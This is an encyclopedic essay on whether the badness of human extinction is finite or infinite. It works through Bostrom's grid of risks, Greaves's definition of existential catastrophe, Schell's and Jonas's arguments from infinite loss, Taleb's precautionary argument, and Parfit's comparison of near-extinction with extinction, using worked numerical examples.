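# Human extinction as a terminal outcome, and whether its badness must be finite

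## What makes an outcome terminal, and what it means for badness to be finite

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity. Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed every living person would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about how terrible, and about whether its badness would be finite. Some think it would be infinitely bad. Others think it would be finitely bad, but far worse than a disaster whose few survivors rebuild. Still others think that the end of humanity would add little to the badness of the deaths themselves. One argument that bears on all these views is that nothing in a finite world can be infinitely bad. The dispute belongs to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Much of it depends on the words "terminal" and "finite", which both have more than one meaning.

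### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. Scope runs from one person (personal) through a particular group or place (local) to the whole of humankind and its successors (global). Intensity has just two levels, endurable and terminal. That makes six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
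| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension, which Bostrom laid over the other two.

A harm is endurable, however large, if its victims can recover from it or find ways of coping. Bostrom is explicit that an endurable harm may still be unacceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable, as would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A terminal harm destroys its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for individuals include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and his examples for whole groups include genocide and permanent enslavement.

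The philosopher Émile Torres (2015) pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that a reader would expect a "terminal" event to end the human lineage, but Bostrom's category includes events that people survive. Torres thinks the category therefore overlaps with the endurable. This seems a fair complaint about the label, but grouping a life sentence with a death still makes some sense, because neither victim gets back what the harm took away.

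An outcome's place on the grid also depends on whom it is being assessed for. Bostrom notes that the decade-long Reich, endurable for humanity, could be terminal for persecuted peoples, and that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities it hit. Torres adds the case of ageing, which kills every individual while the population survives.

### Three meanings of "nothing afterward matters"

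People naturally say that nothing matters after a terminal outcome. This can mean that no one remains for whom anything could be good or bad, that nothing will ever repair the loss, or that no later decision makes any difference. People probably rarely separate these meanings because all three can seem true when the last human dies, but in other cases some are true and others false.

A prisoner who will never be released has suffered an irreparable loss, but each day in the cell can still be better or worse for him, partly because of what he decides to do with it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a global version. A dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, but only the regime's inner core knows that its technology has made its rule permanent. People's lives can still go well or badly, and although the resistance cannot achieve its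 aim, its decisions still affect much else.

Repair is never strictly impossible. Greaves observes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. So "beyond repair" has to mean something like "with next to no chance of repair", which leaves open how small the chance must be. Greaves imagines another dictatorship, this one with about a 1% chance of falling, and argues that the takeover should still count as a catastrophe. Torres worries that the word "permanent", taken literally, excludes a civilization that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers.

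Human extinction would not necessarily be terminal for other animals, which would probably outlive humanity in many scenarios and continue to feel pleasure and pain. So human extinction does not by itself mean that no one remains for whom things can be good or bad. The claim about decisions is closer to the truth, since no surviving animal could plan a recovery. Torres asks whether intelligent life would have ended if a long volcanic winter killed all humans but not all chimpanzees, and doubts that any fact settles where intelligence begins.

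Greaves thinks human extinction would plausibly be a massive loss even if other species survived. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other species, and only humans have the technology to raise their numbers and living standards or any realistic prospect of settling other planets. This argument is about the size of the loss and doesn't imply that other animals' lives don't matter. Some of the writers she cites hold that early human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species. The claim that "nothing afterward matters" is therefore defensible only in the narrow sense that nothing afterward is good or bad for humans.

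### A state with no exit

A simple model makes the consequences easier to see. Divide the future into centuries and give each one a number for how well it goes for humanity. Extinction is then what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh define as a state with no way out once a process has entered it. Each century in that state adds zero, because no human exists to gain or lose anything. If extinction comes in century T, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the values of the centuries, the total is

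v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T + 0 + 0 + 0 + …

The Edinburgh notes distinguish an absorbing state, which a process never leaves, from a terminating one, which ends the process. Both give the same total if every later century is assigned a value of zero. But the absorbing state describes extinction better, because time continues and animals may still have good and bad centuries.

Because the model assigns zero to every period after extinction, no later good can make up for the catastrophe and no later harm can add to it. A bombed city may be rebuilt better than it was, and a century of peace may follow a war, but nothing after extinction can offset the loss. No human suffers from humanity's absence, and being extinct for a billion years is no worse for anyone than being extinct for a day. On this model, then, the badness of extinction cannot accumulate while humanity is extinct. It must lie in how extinction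 happens, including the pain, fear and early deaths, or in a comparison with the future that would otherwise have followed.

How bad extinction is by comparison depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. In an invented example, humanity has two good centuries, worth 5 each, and then a third worth −20, in which a catastrophe kills everyone. The total is −10. Without the catastrophe there would have been ten centuries at 5 each, for a total of 50, so extinction is 60 worse. The third century accounts for 25 of that difference (−20 instead of 5), and the seven centuries that never happened account for the other 35. If those seven centuries would instead have been miserable, at −5 each, survival would have totaled −20, and extinction, still at −10, would be better by 10. The catastrophe and the empty state that follows it are the same in both calculations.

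The main disagreement about extinction is over whether the missing centuries are a loss. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths of billions. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh, in a lecture on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026), argues that extinction is more than a very large shock because it removes all future welfare. Someone who thinks extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the missing centuries are a loss.

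Setting the value of the empty centuries at zero is a smaller assumption than it looks, because adding 3 to every century, lived or empty, raises each ten-century total by 30 and leaves the gap between the totals at 60. Greaves makes the same point about her own measure of humanity's future, which is a difference in value and so doesn't depend on where zero is set. The gap between a lived century and an empty one does need an argument, and the model doesn't provide one.

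Assigning zero to every later century fits only extinction. A permanently crippled humanity can never recover either, but its later centuries still have value, good or bad. Under an unbreakable tyranny worth −5 a century, the harm keeps growing, and small kindnesses still matter. Bostrom uses "terminal" for both situations, so the argument that nothing can make a terminal outcome worse holds for extinction but fails for enslavement.

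### Extinction, near-extinction and existential catastrophe

Greaves starts with the obvious definition of human extinction, the end of the human species, and revises it in two ways. First, she limits it to premature extinction, because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe (the distant time when no usable energy remains). Second, she broadens it beyond the human species, because it need not be a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into something else or gave way to other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience. The broader category includes settlers on other planets, who would keep humanity going after the Earth became uninhabitable, but not an unrelated alien civilization, which would not make up for the loss of life from Earth. Her final definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating,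 intelligent, sentient life".

*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term. Greaves wants it to cover events that people survive but that are about as bad as premature extinction, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, a permanent world tyranny, or a change in climate that causes a lasting reduction in the number of people the Earth can support. She prefers to define it as an event that permanently reduces humanity's expected value by a large fraction. The expected value of an uncertain future is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves measures the fraction relative to a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly.

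Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a small chance of escape shows how the definition works. Suppose the painless baseline is 0, the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and it will be worth 100 again if the regime falls and 5 if it does not. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, a loss of about 94%. Greaves deliberately leaves the threshold vague, mentioning 90% and 50% as reasonable choices, and the loss exceeds both. The takeover therefore meets the definition even though recovery is still possible, which is an advantage over definitions that require the loss to be literally irreversible.

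The word "permanent" in Greaves's definition adds a separate requirement. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, all of whom live in unrelieved torment and leave no descendants, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in premature extinction. The case is unrealistic, as she admits, but it shows that being terminal and being very bad are different properties, since an outcome from which humanity recovers can be as bad as a terminal one.

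Existential catastrophes are bad by definition, whereas "extinction" only describes what happens. This is a reason to prefer the narrower term when asking how bad extinction would be. Greaves uses premature extinction as her benchmark on the assumption that it would be enormously bad. She says this assumption is controversial because it depends on whether adding happy people to the world has value, and on how much suffering weighs against happiness.

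Near-extinction is a disaster that kills almost everyone but leaves survivors who can rebuild. It is the natural comparison for extinction, and Derek Parfit used it when he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman who can just about feed themselves and have children but can never restore the population. The species still exists, and a utilitarian who adds up happiness would count a few decent lives as better than none. But the outcome is terminal because the population can never recover, and it shares most of what makes people fear extinction.

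Finneron-Burns goes further and concludes that humanity has also ended if a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or if every human life is wretched, because she takes "humanity" to mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. This definition captures much of what people want to preserve. But because it includes flourishing, it makes the end of humanity the end of something good by definition, and nobody who doubts that extinction would be bad will accept it.

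The case is harder if humanity leaves successors. In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres separates "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors. (Bostrom uses "terminal" more broadly.) Greaves would not automatically count replacement by intelligent, sentient successors as a catastrophe, while Finneron-Burns would say that humanity was over. The row of zeros presupposes final extinction. If successors exist and their lives count, later centuries have values again, which the total has to include.

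### Finite, bounded, infinite, lexically worse

An outcome's badness is finite when some number, however large, measures it. A loss of a trillion trillion is finite, and twice that loss is worse.

A scale of badness is bounded when there is some number that no outcome on it exceeds. The losses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are each finite, but they have no bound, because doubling eventually passes any number. The losses 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on also get worse at every step, but none of them exceeds 1. Since finiteness applies to each outcome separately and boundedness applies to the whole scale, showing that every possible catastrophe is finitely bad does not show that there is a limit to how bad catastrophes can be.

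An infinite loss is greater than every finite number. For example, a loss of 1 every year forever is infinite, because the running total eventually exceeds any finite number. The loss from extinction depends on the future it replaces, so its permanence alone doesn't make the loss infinite. If humanity would have died out eventually anyway, only the years up to that point are lost.

One outcome is lexically worse than another when it is worse than any amount of the other. The term comes from dictionary order, where words starting with "b" come before words starting with "c" whatever letters follow. Suppose we give each outcome two numbers. The first is 1 if humanity dies out and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the number of headaches. The outcome with the higher first number is worse, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are tied. Then (1, 0) is worse than (0, n) for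 every n, even though every number is finite.

People often treat "lexically worse" and "infinitely bad" as the same, but they rank outcomes differently. Adding a loss of 5 to an infinite loss still gives an infinite loss, so if extinction is infinitely bad, an agonizing extinction is no worse than a painless one. The two-number ranking counts the agonizing extinction, (1, 5), as worse than the painless one, (1, 0), as it surely should. However, this ranking violates continuity, the axiom that for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

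### Numbers for outcomes

Calculating an expected value requires a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Many utility functions fit the same ranking. Extinction, near-extinction and peace could be scored 0, 50 and 100, or 0, 90 and 100, and the order would be the same. But the spacing matters when outcomes are uncertain. A gamble with a 60% chance of peace and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60 on either scale, which is better than certain near-extinction on the first scale (50) but much worse on the second (90). In these terms, saying that extinction is *far* worse than near-extinction means scoring near-extinction close to peace and refusing gambles like this one.

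The same freedom affects whether a scale has a bound. The same four disasters, ranked in the same order, can be scored as losses of 1, 2, 4 and 8 or of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16. On the doubling scale, the third disaster for certain is exactly as bad as an even chance of the fourth or no loss, at 4 each. On the bounded scale, which stays below 1, the certain disaster is a loss of 7/8 and the gamble an expected loss of only 15/32, so the gamble is much better. A ranking of disasters from bad to worse therefore cannot show whether their badness has a limit. A count of the dead cannot show this either, because it may grow without end while each further disaster lowers utility by less and less, as on the bounded scale.

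## The view that human extinction is an infinite loss

Some writers think that any finite number understates the loss from human extinction. They argue that no benefit could be large enough to justify a risk of extinction, so people should not weigh the two against each other. Versions of this argument have appeared in debates about nuclear weapons, modern technology in general and genetically modified crops.

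### Extinction and the frame of life

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) addressed the danger of nuclear war when the world had some fifty thousand warheads. He granted that war might never come, and that there were substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely even if it did, because the two sides might hold weapons back and the natural world might prove resilient. He didn't claim that a full-scale war would kill everyone, but nobody could rule it out, so he asked how people should treat the mere possibility.

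Schell starts from the claim that every earlier risk lay "within the frame of life". A lost war defeats some human purposes, but the survivors have others. Extinction would fall outside that frame because it would end every human purpose for all time. Schell infers that people have no right to treat it like the risks they run in ordinary affairs. In what he calls a mathematical analogy, he says that the chance of extinction may be only a fraction, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He argues that people therefore must not gamble, because if they lose, no one will ever get another chance. He concludes that the possibility of extinction and its certainty, though very different scientifically, are morally the same.

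Schell also thinks that extinction involves two separate losses: the deaths of everyone alive, and the loss of all the generations who would have followed. Nuclear extinction would bring both at once, so he separates them by imagining two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million on a habitable Earth, and their descendants may restore the population. In the second, a substance in the environment sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so humanity gradually dies out without anyone dying early. Schell calls the loss of the species a "second death", which he says cuts off birth, whereas ordinary death cuts off life.

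The sterility case is a useful test because it removes the early deaths and leaves only the missing generations. Anyone who still finds the outcome terrible, even if the last people are content, believes that extinction involves a loss beyond those deaths. The case doesn't show how large that loss is, and Schell was puzzled about who would suffer it. He wrote that extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody", since the living will be dead and the unborn cannot mourn a life they never had.

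He looked for the loss in what people share. The philosopher Hannah Arendt used the term "common world" for the institutions, works and knowledge that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. One person's death leaves the common world intact, but extinction would destroy it. This helps explain why extinction matters to people who will be dead anyway, but it gives no reason to think the loss is infinite.

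### Infinite or unmeasurable

Schell's phrase "humanly speaking" limits the infinity in his analogy to the view from within human life. He says that from outside, as an episode in the history of life on Earth, extinction might be a limited setback, perhaps no greater than the end of the dinosaurs, but that from within, its proportions are more than anyone can grasp.

Schell supports that view with an argument about standards of value. Nothing is useful without people to use it. Justice requires a society, and beauty and truth require minds to perceive them. He argues that because all these standards depend on the existence of humankind, none can be used to measure its worth. He calls man "the measurer", who "is himself measureless". He even denies that people can say, in any simple sense, that the end of the world would be bad and its continuation good.

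This argument undermines the analogy it is supposed to support. An infinite loss can be ranked above every finite one, but a loss that no standard can measure can't be ranked at all, and it makes no sense to speak of a fraction of it. The argument also seems too strong. People can judge now that a lifeless planet would contain no justice and no friendship, just as they can care what happens to their children after their own deaths. Someone alive has to make the judgment, but the situation they are judging doesn't have to include anyone.

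Schell argues better in his reply to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that humanity might have to risk all life for the sake of a life worth living. Schell answers that freedom and other such values exist only within human life, so sacrificing the species to save one of them is like burning down a house to redecorate the living room. That is convincing, but only because a house is worth more than one of its rooms. If the house is worth 100 and the room 10, burning the house is foolish even though both values are finite. The comparison also doesn't settle how much risk to the house would be acceptable to save the room from certain destruction. With these values, any risk below 10% would be acceptable.

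Schell says explicitly that the goal of preventing extinction does not justify crimes. He had seen Soviet officials accuse critics of wrecking détente, the easing of Cold War tensions, and had seen President Nixon present his own abuses of power as minor compared with peace. But if extinction were literally an infinite loss and everything else were finite, any cruelty that lowered the risk would be justified. This suggests that Schell's view is closer to an absolute prohibition than to a calculation. People must never cause extinction, whatever they hope to gain, but there are also things they must not do to prevent it.

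### Whether a possibility counts as a certainty

If the loss is infinite, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an infinite expected loss, and so does a nine-in-ten chance. It doesn't follow that people should treat the two chances alike, since a treaty that lowered the risk from nine in ten to one in a million would be one of the greatest achievements in history. The equality shows only that expected value can't rank options that all have an infinite expected loss. The obvious remedy is to compare the probabilities directly and prefer the smaller one, which treats a possibility differently from a certainty.

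Schell needs this difference too. He argues that humanity cannot unlearn how to build nuclear weapons, so some nation could build them again even after complete disarmament, and self-extinction will, as far as anyone can tell, always be possible. He supports arms-control talks as short-term measures and wants political arrangements that would keep the danger further away. By his account, then, no policy brings the risk to zero, so "no right to gamble" cannot mean that people must avoid all risk of extinction. It could mean that they should keep the risk as low as they can, or never knowingly add to it.

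His conclusion is easier to defend when it applies to a particular decision. He says that people should act as though they knew that *using* nuclear weapons would end the species. For a leader deciding whether to launch, a real chance of extinction should rule out launching as firmly as certainty would. But a large finite loss would also rule it out. If victory were worth 1 and extinction were a loss of a million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 1,000, far more than victory is worth.

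### When forecasts conflict

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that forecasts of doom from powerful technologies should take priority over forecasts of bliss.

One of Jonas's reasons, Young explains in *Hans Jonas*, is that people have enormous technological power but do not know its long-term effects, a combination Jonas saw as a crisis. Earlier ethics dealt with how people should treat their neighbors and left out both future generations and the rest of nature. Small decisions can also add up to large effects that nobody intended. Jonas held that human action contains an element of wager, but his first principle is that no one may ever put the existence of human life at stake. Young traces this principle to Jonas's belief that nature has a kind of "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life, which he considered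 good in itself.

Suppose equally competent experts disagree about a new technology. Some predict that it will end poverty and others that it will end humanity, and nobody can put a probability on either forecast. If people heed a mistaken warning, they lose the benefits for a time but can look for them again later, whereas if they ignore a correct one, they cannot try again. The irreversibility of the second mistake is a good reason to give the warning extra weight, but a finite loss can be irreversible too.

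The rule of giving priority to the worse forecast helps less when disaster is predicted for both options. Suppose the same technology could also prevent a deadly pandemic. Then one group predicts disaster if people adopt it, another predicts disaster if they don't, and the rule no longer favors either side. People would have to ask how likely each disaster was, which the rule was supposed to let them avoid. Even with only one forecast of disaster, they would have to ask this if they wanted to ignore unfounded warnings.

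Jonas was right that people shouldn't judge warnings simply by whether the disaster arrives. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his remark that "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterward because things had turned out well. An uneventful century can follow either a warning that worked or a baseless one, so we can't distinguish them by the record alone. Declining to judge warnings simply by outcomes protects good forecasters from unfair criticism, but it also makes bad ones harder to detect.

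### Ruin and infinite cost

Jonas's ideas are closely related to the precautionary principle, which in its usual forms calls for protective action before danger is fully proven. Bertrand (2019) notes that the scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson credits Jonas with formulating it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, tried to give the principle a basis in probability theory. Their version applies when an action might cause severe harm to public health or the environment on a global scale. Under this version, nobody should take such an action unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on the action's supporters.

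The argument rests on the difference between ruin and recoverable harm. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop playing. Taleb and colleagues count the extinction of a species as ruin. For local harms from which people can recover, they accept cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected gains with expected losses. They reject it for ruin because they think the loss is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, and they assume the possible gains are finite.

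They give two reasons for calling the loss infinite. First, they measure a harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, so they count a harm that lasts forever as infinite. But a permanent harm can have a finite total. If the loss is 1 in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2. For extinction, the total could be infinite only if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever.

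Their second reason is that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth. As the destruction approaches 100%, they say, the harm grows towards infinity, because people value the future that would be lost. The first claim is plausible, but a finite scale can also express it. Destroying a tenth of humanity could count as 10, nine-tenths as 90, and all of it as a million. This scale also fits their own distinction better. After a disaster that kills 99.9% of people, the survivors may still rebuild, so most of the future may remain. The special loss comes when nobody can rebuild, which supports a sudden jump at the end of the scale rather than a steady climb towards infinity.

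An infinite loss also makes it hard to dismiss remote risks, which Taleb and colleagues want to do. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, and conclude that some kinds of risk, such as ending life on Earth by scratching one's nose, have "practically" zero probability. But if the loss is infinite, the expected loss is finite only when the probability is exactly zero. They accept this when they say that any uncertainty about whether a probability is really zero brings the infinities back. If the loss is finite, people can ignore a sufficiently remote risk because its expected loss is tiny.

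### How small risks add up

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin becomes almost certain if someone keeps taking a small risk of it. The person takes the risk as a one-off, survives, and takes it again for the same reason.

The calculation is short. Let p be the chance of ruin each time. The chance of surviving once is 1 − p. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is whatever remains:

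1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because humanity faces the later risks only if it survives the earlier ones.

| Period | Chance of extinction at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 63% |
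| 5,000 years | 99.3% |

The percentages in this calculation would be the same whether the loss from extinction were infinite, large or trivial. The repetition argument can therefore be sound even if the argument about infinite loss fails. It also shows why it is a mistake to consider each year's risk separately. A government that does so may think 0.1% negligible every time and never notice that its policy will probably end in disaster.

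The argument depends on the risk persisting. If the chance of extinction were 10% this century and then halved in every later century, humanity would have about an 81% chance of never dying out from this cause. People can also limit how often they take a risk. A hundred exposures at 1 in 10,000 each carry a total risk of about 1%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable" because, they argue, if one exposure is reasonable, so is the next. But someone can reasonably accept a few exposures and refuse thousands.

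A policy can be worth having even if it makes eventual extinction nearly certain, because its benefits add up too. Suppose a technology carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, and extinction is a loss of 1,000 units whenever it happens. On average the technology runs for 1,000 years before the catastrophe. A benefit of 2 units a year would give an expected total of 2,000, which is more than the loss, while a benefit of 0.5 units a year would give only 500. Extinction is certain in the long run in both cases, but only the second policy is a bad one. The example treats the loss from extinction as fixed and finite. Opponents of the technology could reply that 1,000 is far too low, but that is a claim about the size of the loss, which the repetition argument doesn't establish.

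### One life and the life of humanity

Critics of strict precaution often say that people risk death whenever they cross a road, so a rule against all risk of ruin would keep everyone at home. Taleb and colleagues reply in *The Precautionary Principle* that a human life is limited anyway, and that one person's fatal mistake doesn't usually spread to others and may even teach them to be careful. Societies and ecosystems have no such built-in limit, they argue, and the aim should be to make them "as close to immortal as possible". Schell similarly says that death is part of the plan of an individual organism, but that a species has no fixed term and can last as long as its environment allows.

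A constant yearly risk adds up over time. A person who faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for fifty years has about a 5% chance of dying from it, while humanity, facing the same yearly risk of extinction for a thousand years, has a 63% chance of dying out. A risk that a person can sensibly accept for a lifetime may therefore be far too high for a species that could survive much longer. Humanity also has more to lose, because extinction can take away thousands or millions of years, whereas a person's early death takes away decades at most.

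This is a strong case for treating humanity differently from a person, but it depends on a difference in lifespan. A species with no fixed lifespan may still die out in every possible future, in which case its lifespan has no upper limit but is always finite. "As close to immortal as possible" describes such a species well, but it does not support the claim that extinction is an infinite loss.

### If extinction comes eventually

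In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that humanity cannot last forever, because of the heat death of the universe. Some physicists have proposed other accounts of how the universe will end, but Handfield knows of none on which the species could live forever, so avoiding extinction soon would only postpone it.

If humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, the view that extinction as such is an infinite loss faces a serious problem. Preventing a nuclear war would not avoid the loss. Every choice would lead to it with certainty, so comparing probabilities could no longer help anyone choose.

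The philosopher James Lenman, whom Handfield quotes, thought that from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" when the misfortunes of a last generation occur, since they will occur sometime. Handfield argues that there can still be a reason to postpone them, even though nobody can prevent them. Delay benefits the people who would otherwise be last, because they have successors to carry on their projects. It doesn't make the people who become the last generation instead worse off, because they would not have existed without the delay.

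A defender of infinite loss can reply that the evil is *premature* extinction, which is how Greaves defines the catastrophe. This is a good reply, and it matches how people think about death. Everyone dies, but dying at 30 is usually much worse than dying at 80, because of the fifty years in between. But the reply changes the size of the loss. If humanity dies out in year S when it would otherwise have lasted until year L, and each year is worth v, then

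loss = v × (L − S)

Suppose humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years. Extinction in year 1,000 would eliminate 999,000 years of human existence, extinction halfway through would eliminate 500,000, and extinction one year before the end would eliminate one. All three extinctions are permanent and end every human purpose, but the losses differ enormously in size. The years needn't be equally valuable. If a finite number of years are lost and each has a finite value, the total loss is finite. Moving extinction a year earlier adds only that year's value, so there is no date at which the loss becomes infinite.

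Someone could still appeal to a small chance that the physics is wrong and humanity might live forever, but that would be a claim about expected value under uncertainty, not a claim that extinction is an infinite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman made a different argument about expected value under uncertainty. The prohibition in Schell and Jonas can also be defended on the grounds that it concerns what people may do or put at risk, so it can forbid them to destroy humanity even though humanity will die out eventually. But nobody could obey a prohibition on all risk if Schell is right that the danger will never disappear, and a prohibition on only some risks needs a way to decide which ones.

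The argument from repeated risk does not have this problem, because lowering the risk delays extinction. If the only threat were a constant yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If people reduced the risk to 1 in 10,000, the average would rise to 10,000 years. Extinction would still be certain in the long run, but it would come 9,000 years later on average.

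## The view that extinction is a finite loss far greater than near-extinction

A finite loss can still be enormous. Derek Parfit made the best-known case that extinction is such a loss at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive
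3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, near-extinction and extinction, each worse than the one before. He asked whether the difference between peace and near-extinction is larger than the difference between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to say that the first is larger, but he believed that the second was "very much greater".

Parfit's reason was how much history might still lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, he wrote, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. His arithmetic is right, since 5,000 years would be a little under half a second on that scale. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could resume that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

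### Counting the lives

A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would cause about 8.1 billion deaths and leave 82 million survivors. Killing the survivors too would add 82 million deaths, about a hundredth as many. Anyone who counts only deaths will therefore think that the loss from the war is far greater than the further loss from extinction.

The count is far larger if it includes future lives. Bostrom supposes that the Earth could sustain at least a billion people for the billion years it remains habitable. If each life lasts a century, that makes ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^16 lives.

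| Step | Deaths | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From peace to near-extinction | 8.1 billion | None, if recovery is immediate |
| From near-extinction to extinction | 82 million | 10^16 |

On these figures, the step to extinction is about 1.2 million times as large as the step to near-extinction. The figures leave out the time recovery would take. If the Earth stood almost empty for a thousand years, about ten billion future lives would be lost at Bostrom's rate. The step to near-extinction would then be a loss of about 18 billion lives, and the step to extinction would still be about 550,000 times as large. The argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's vastly higher estimates, which assume that people settle other planets or that minds run on computers.

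The losses from near-extinction and extinction can be measured in the same unit and differ only in degree. About 1.2 million separate wars that each killed 99% of people, with a full recovery after each, would together be as bad as one extinction. Because the loss from extinction is finite, a large enough benefit could in principle justify some risk of it.

Bostrom states the assumptions behind the count without defending them. He supposes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. The last assumption matters most here, because if people who never come into existence are no loss, as some philosophers believe, the 10^16 drops out of the table and only the 82 million deaths remain. Schell asked who would suffer the loss of the unborn.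 Bostrom's count doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares only how much good the world would contain.

The future lives also have to be good on the whole, since otherwise their huge number would count in favor of extinction. Mogensen reports that when Parfit returned to this question in 2011, he leaned towards thinking the future would be worth having, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. Mogensen adds that "might" falls far short of "will". This uncertainty is more serious if the future is larger, because a mistake in either direction would be worse.

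### What the last survivors could still save

If we only count lives, extinction is a larger loss of the same kind as near-extinction. Some philosophers think extinction also destroys something that near-extinction leaves intact, which would make it a different kind of loss. That wouldn't make it infinitely bad, or lexically worse than near-extinction. If a book exists in a hundred copies, the book itself is lost only when the last copy burns. Losing the book is a different kind of loss from losing a copy, but the loss can still be finite.

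The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that extinction would destroy a story in progress. He didn't think the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, but he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity had begun long-term endeavors and not completed them. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to find a reason in it that others should accept too.

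Knutzen starts from the fact that human culture accumulates, with each generation building on what earlier ones learned, whereas chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the scientific revolution only a few centuries ago. Knutzen infers that people have hardly begun to explore what they can discover and create, and that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut this development short. Knutzen thinks that progress itself matters, whereas the philosopher Samuel Scheffler emphasizes people's wish to preserve the things they already value. Scheffler's central explanation would allow culture to stay the same forever.

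Only some of humanity's goals can give it a reason to continue. Ending hunger is urgent, but Knutzen points out that it is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason for there to be people. The same goes for building just institutions. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe does give a reason to continue, because nobody can do it unless humanity continues. Knutzen's main example is science, which no single generation could complete.

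This explanation fits Parfit's comparison well. Survivors of the 99% war could take up science again, perhaps centuries later, but after extinction no human could. It also doesn't assume that adding happy people makes the world better. However, it doesn't produce a ratio nearly as large as Parfit's. A few million people might complete a scientific project as well as ten billion could, so this loss doesn't grow in proportion to the number of missing lives. The loss also depends more on whether science recovers than on whether people survive, because people who lived for a million years without regaining science would leave it just as unfinished. Knutzen thinks that missing welfare may also explain part of extinction's badness, which seems right if the loss is supposed to be very large.

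Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that extinction is a special loss because humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain it. He contrasts this view with the idea that people should maximize the number of happy lives. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) explains that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who values tigers in this way has a strong reason to save the last breeding population, but no reason to fill the world with tigers. Similarly, humanity would survive the 99% war but not the killing of the last 82 million people.

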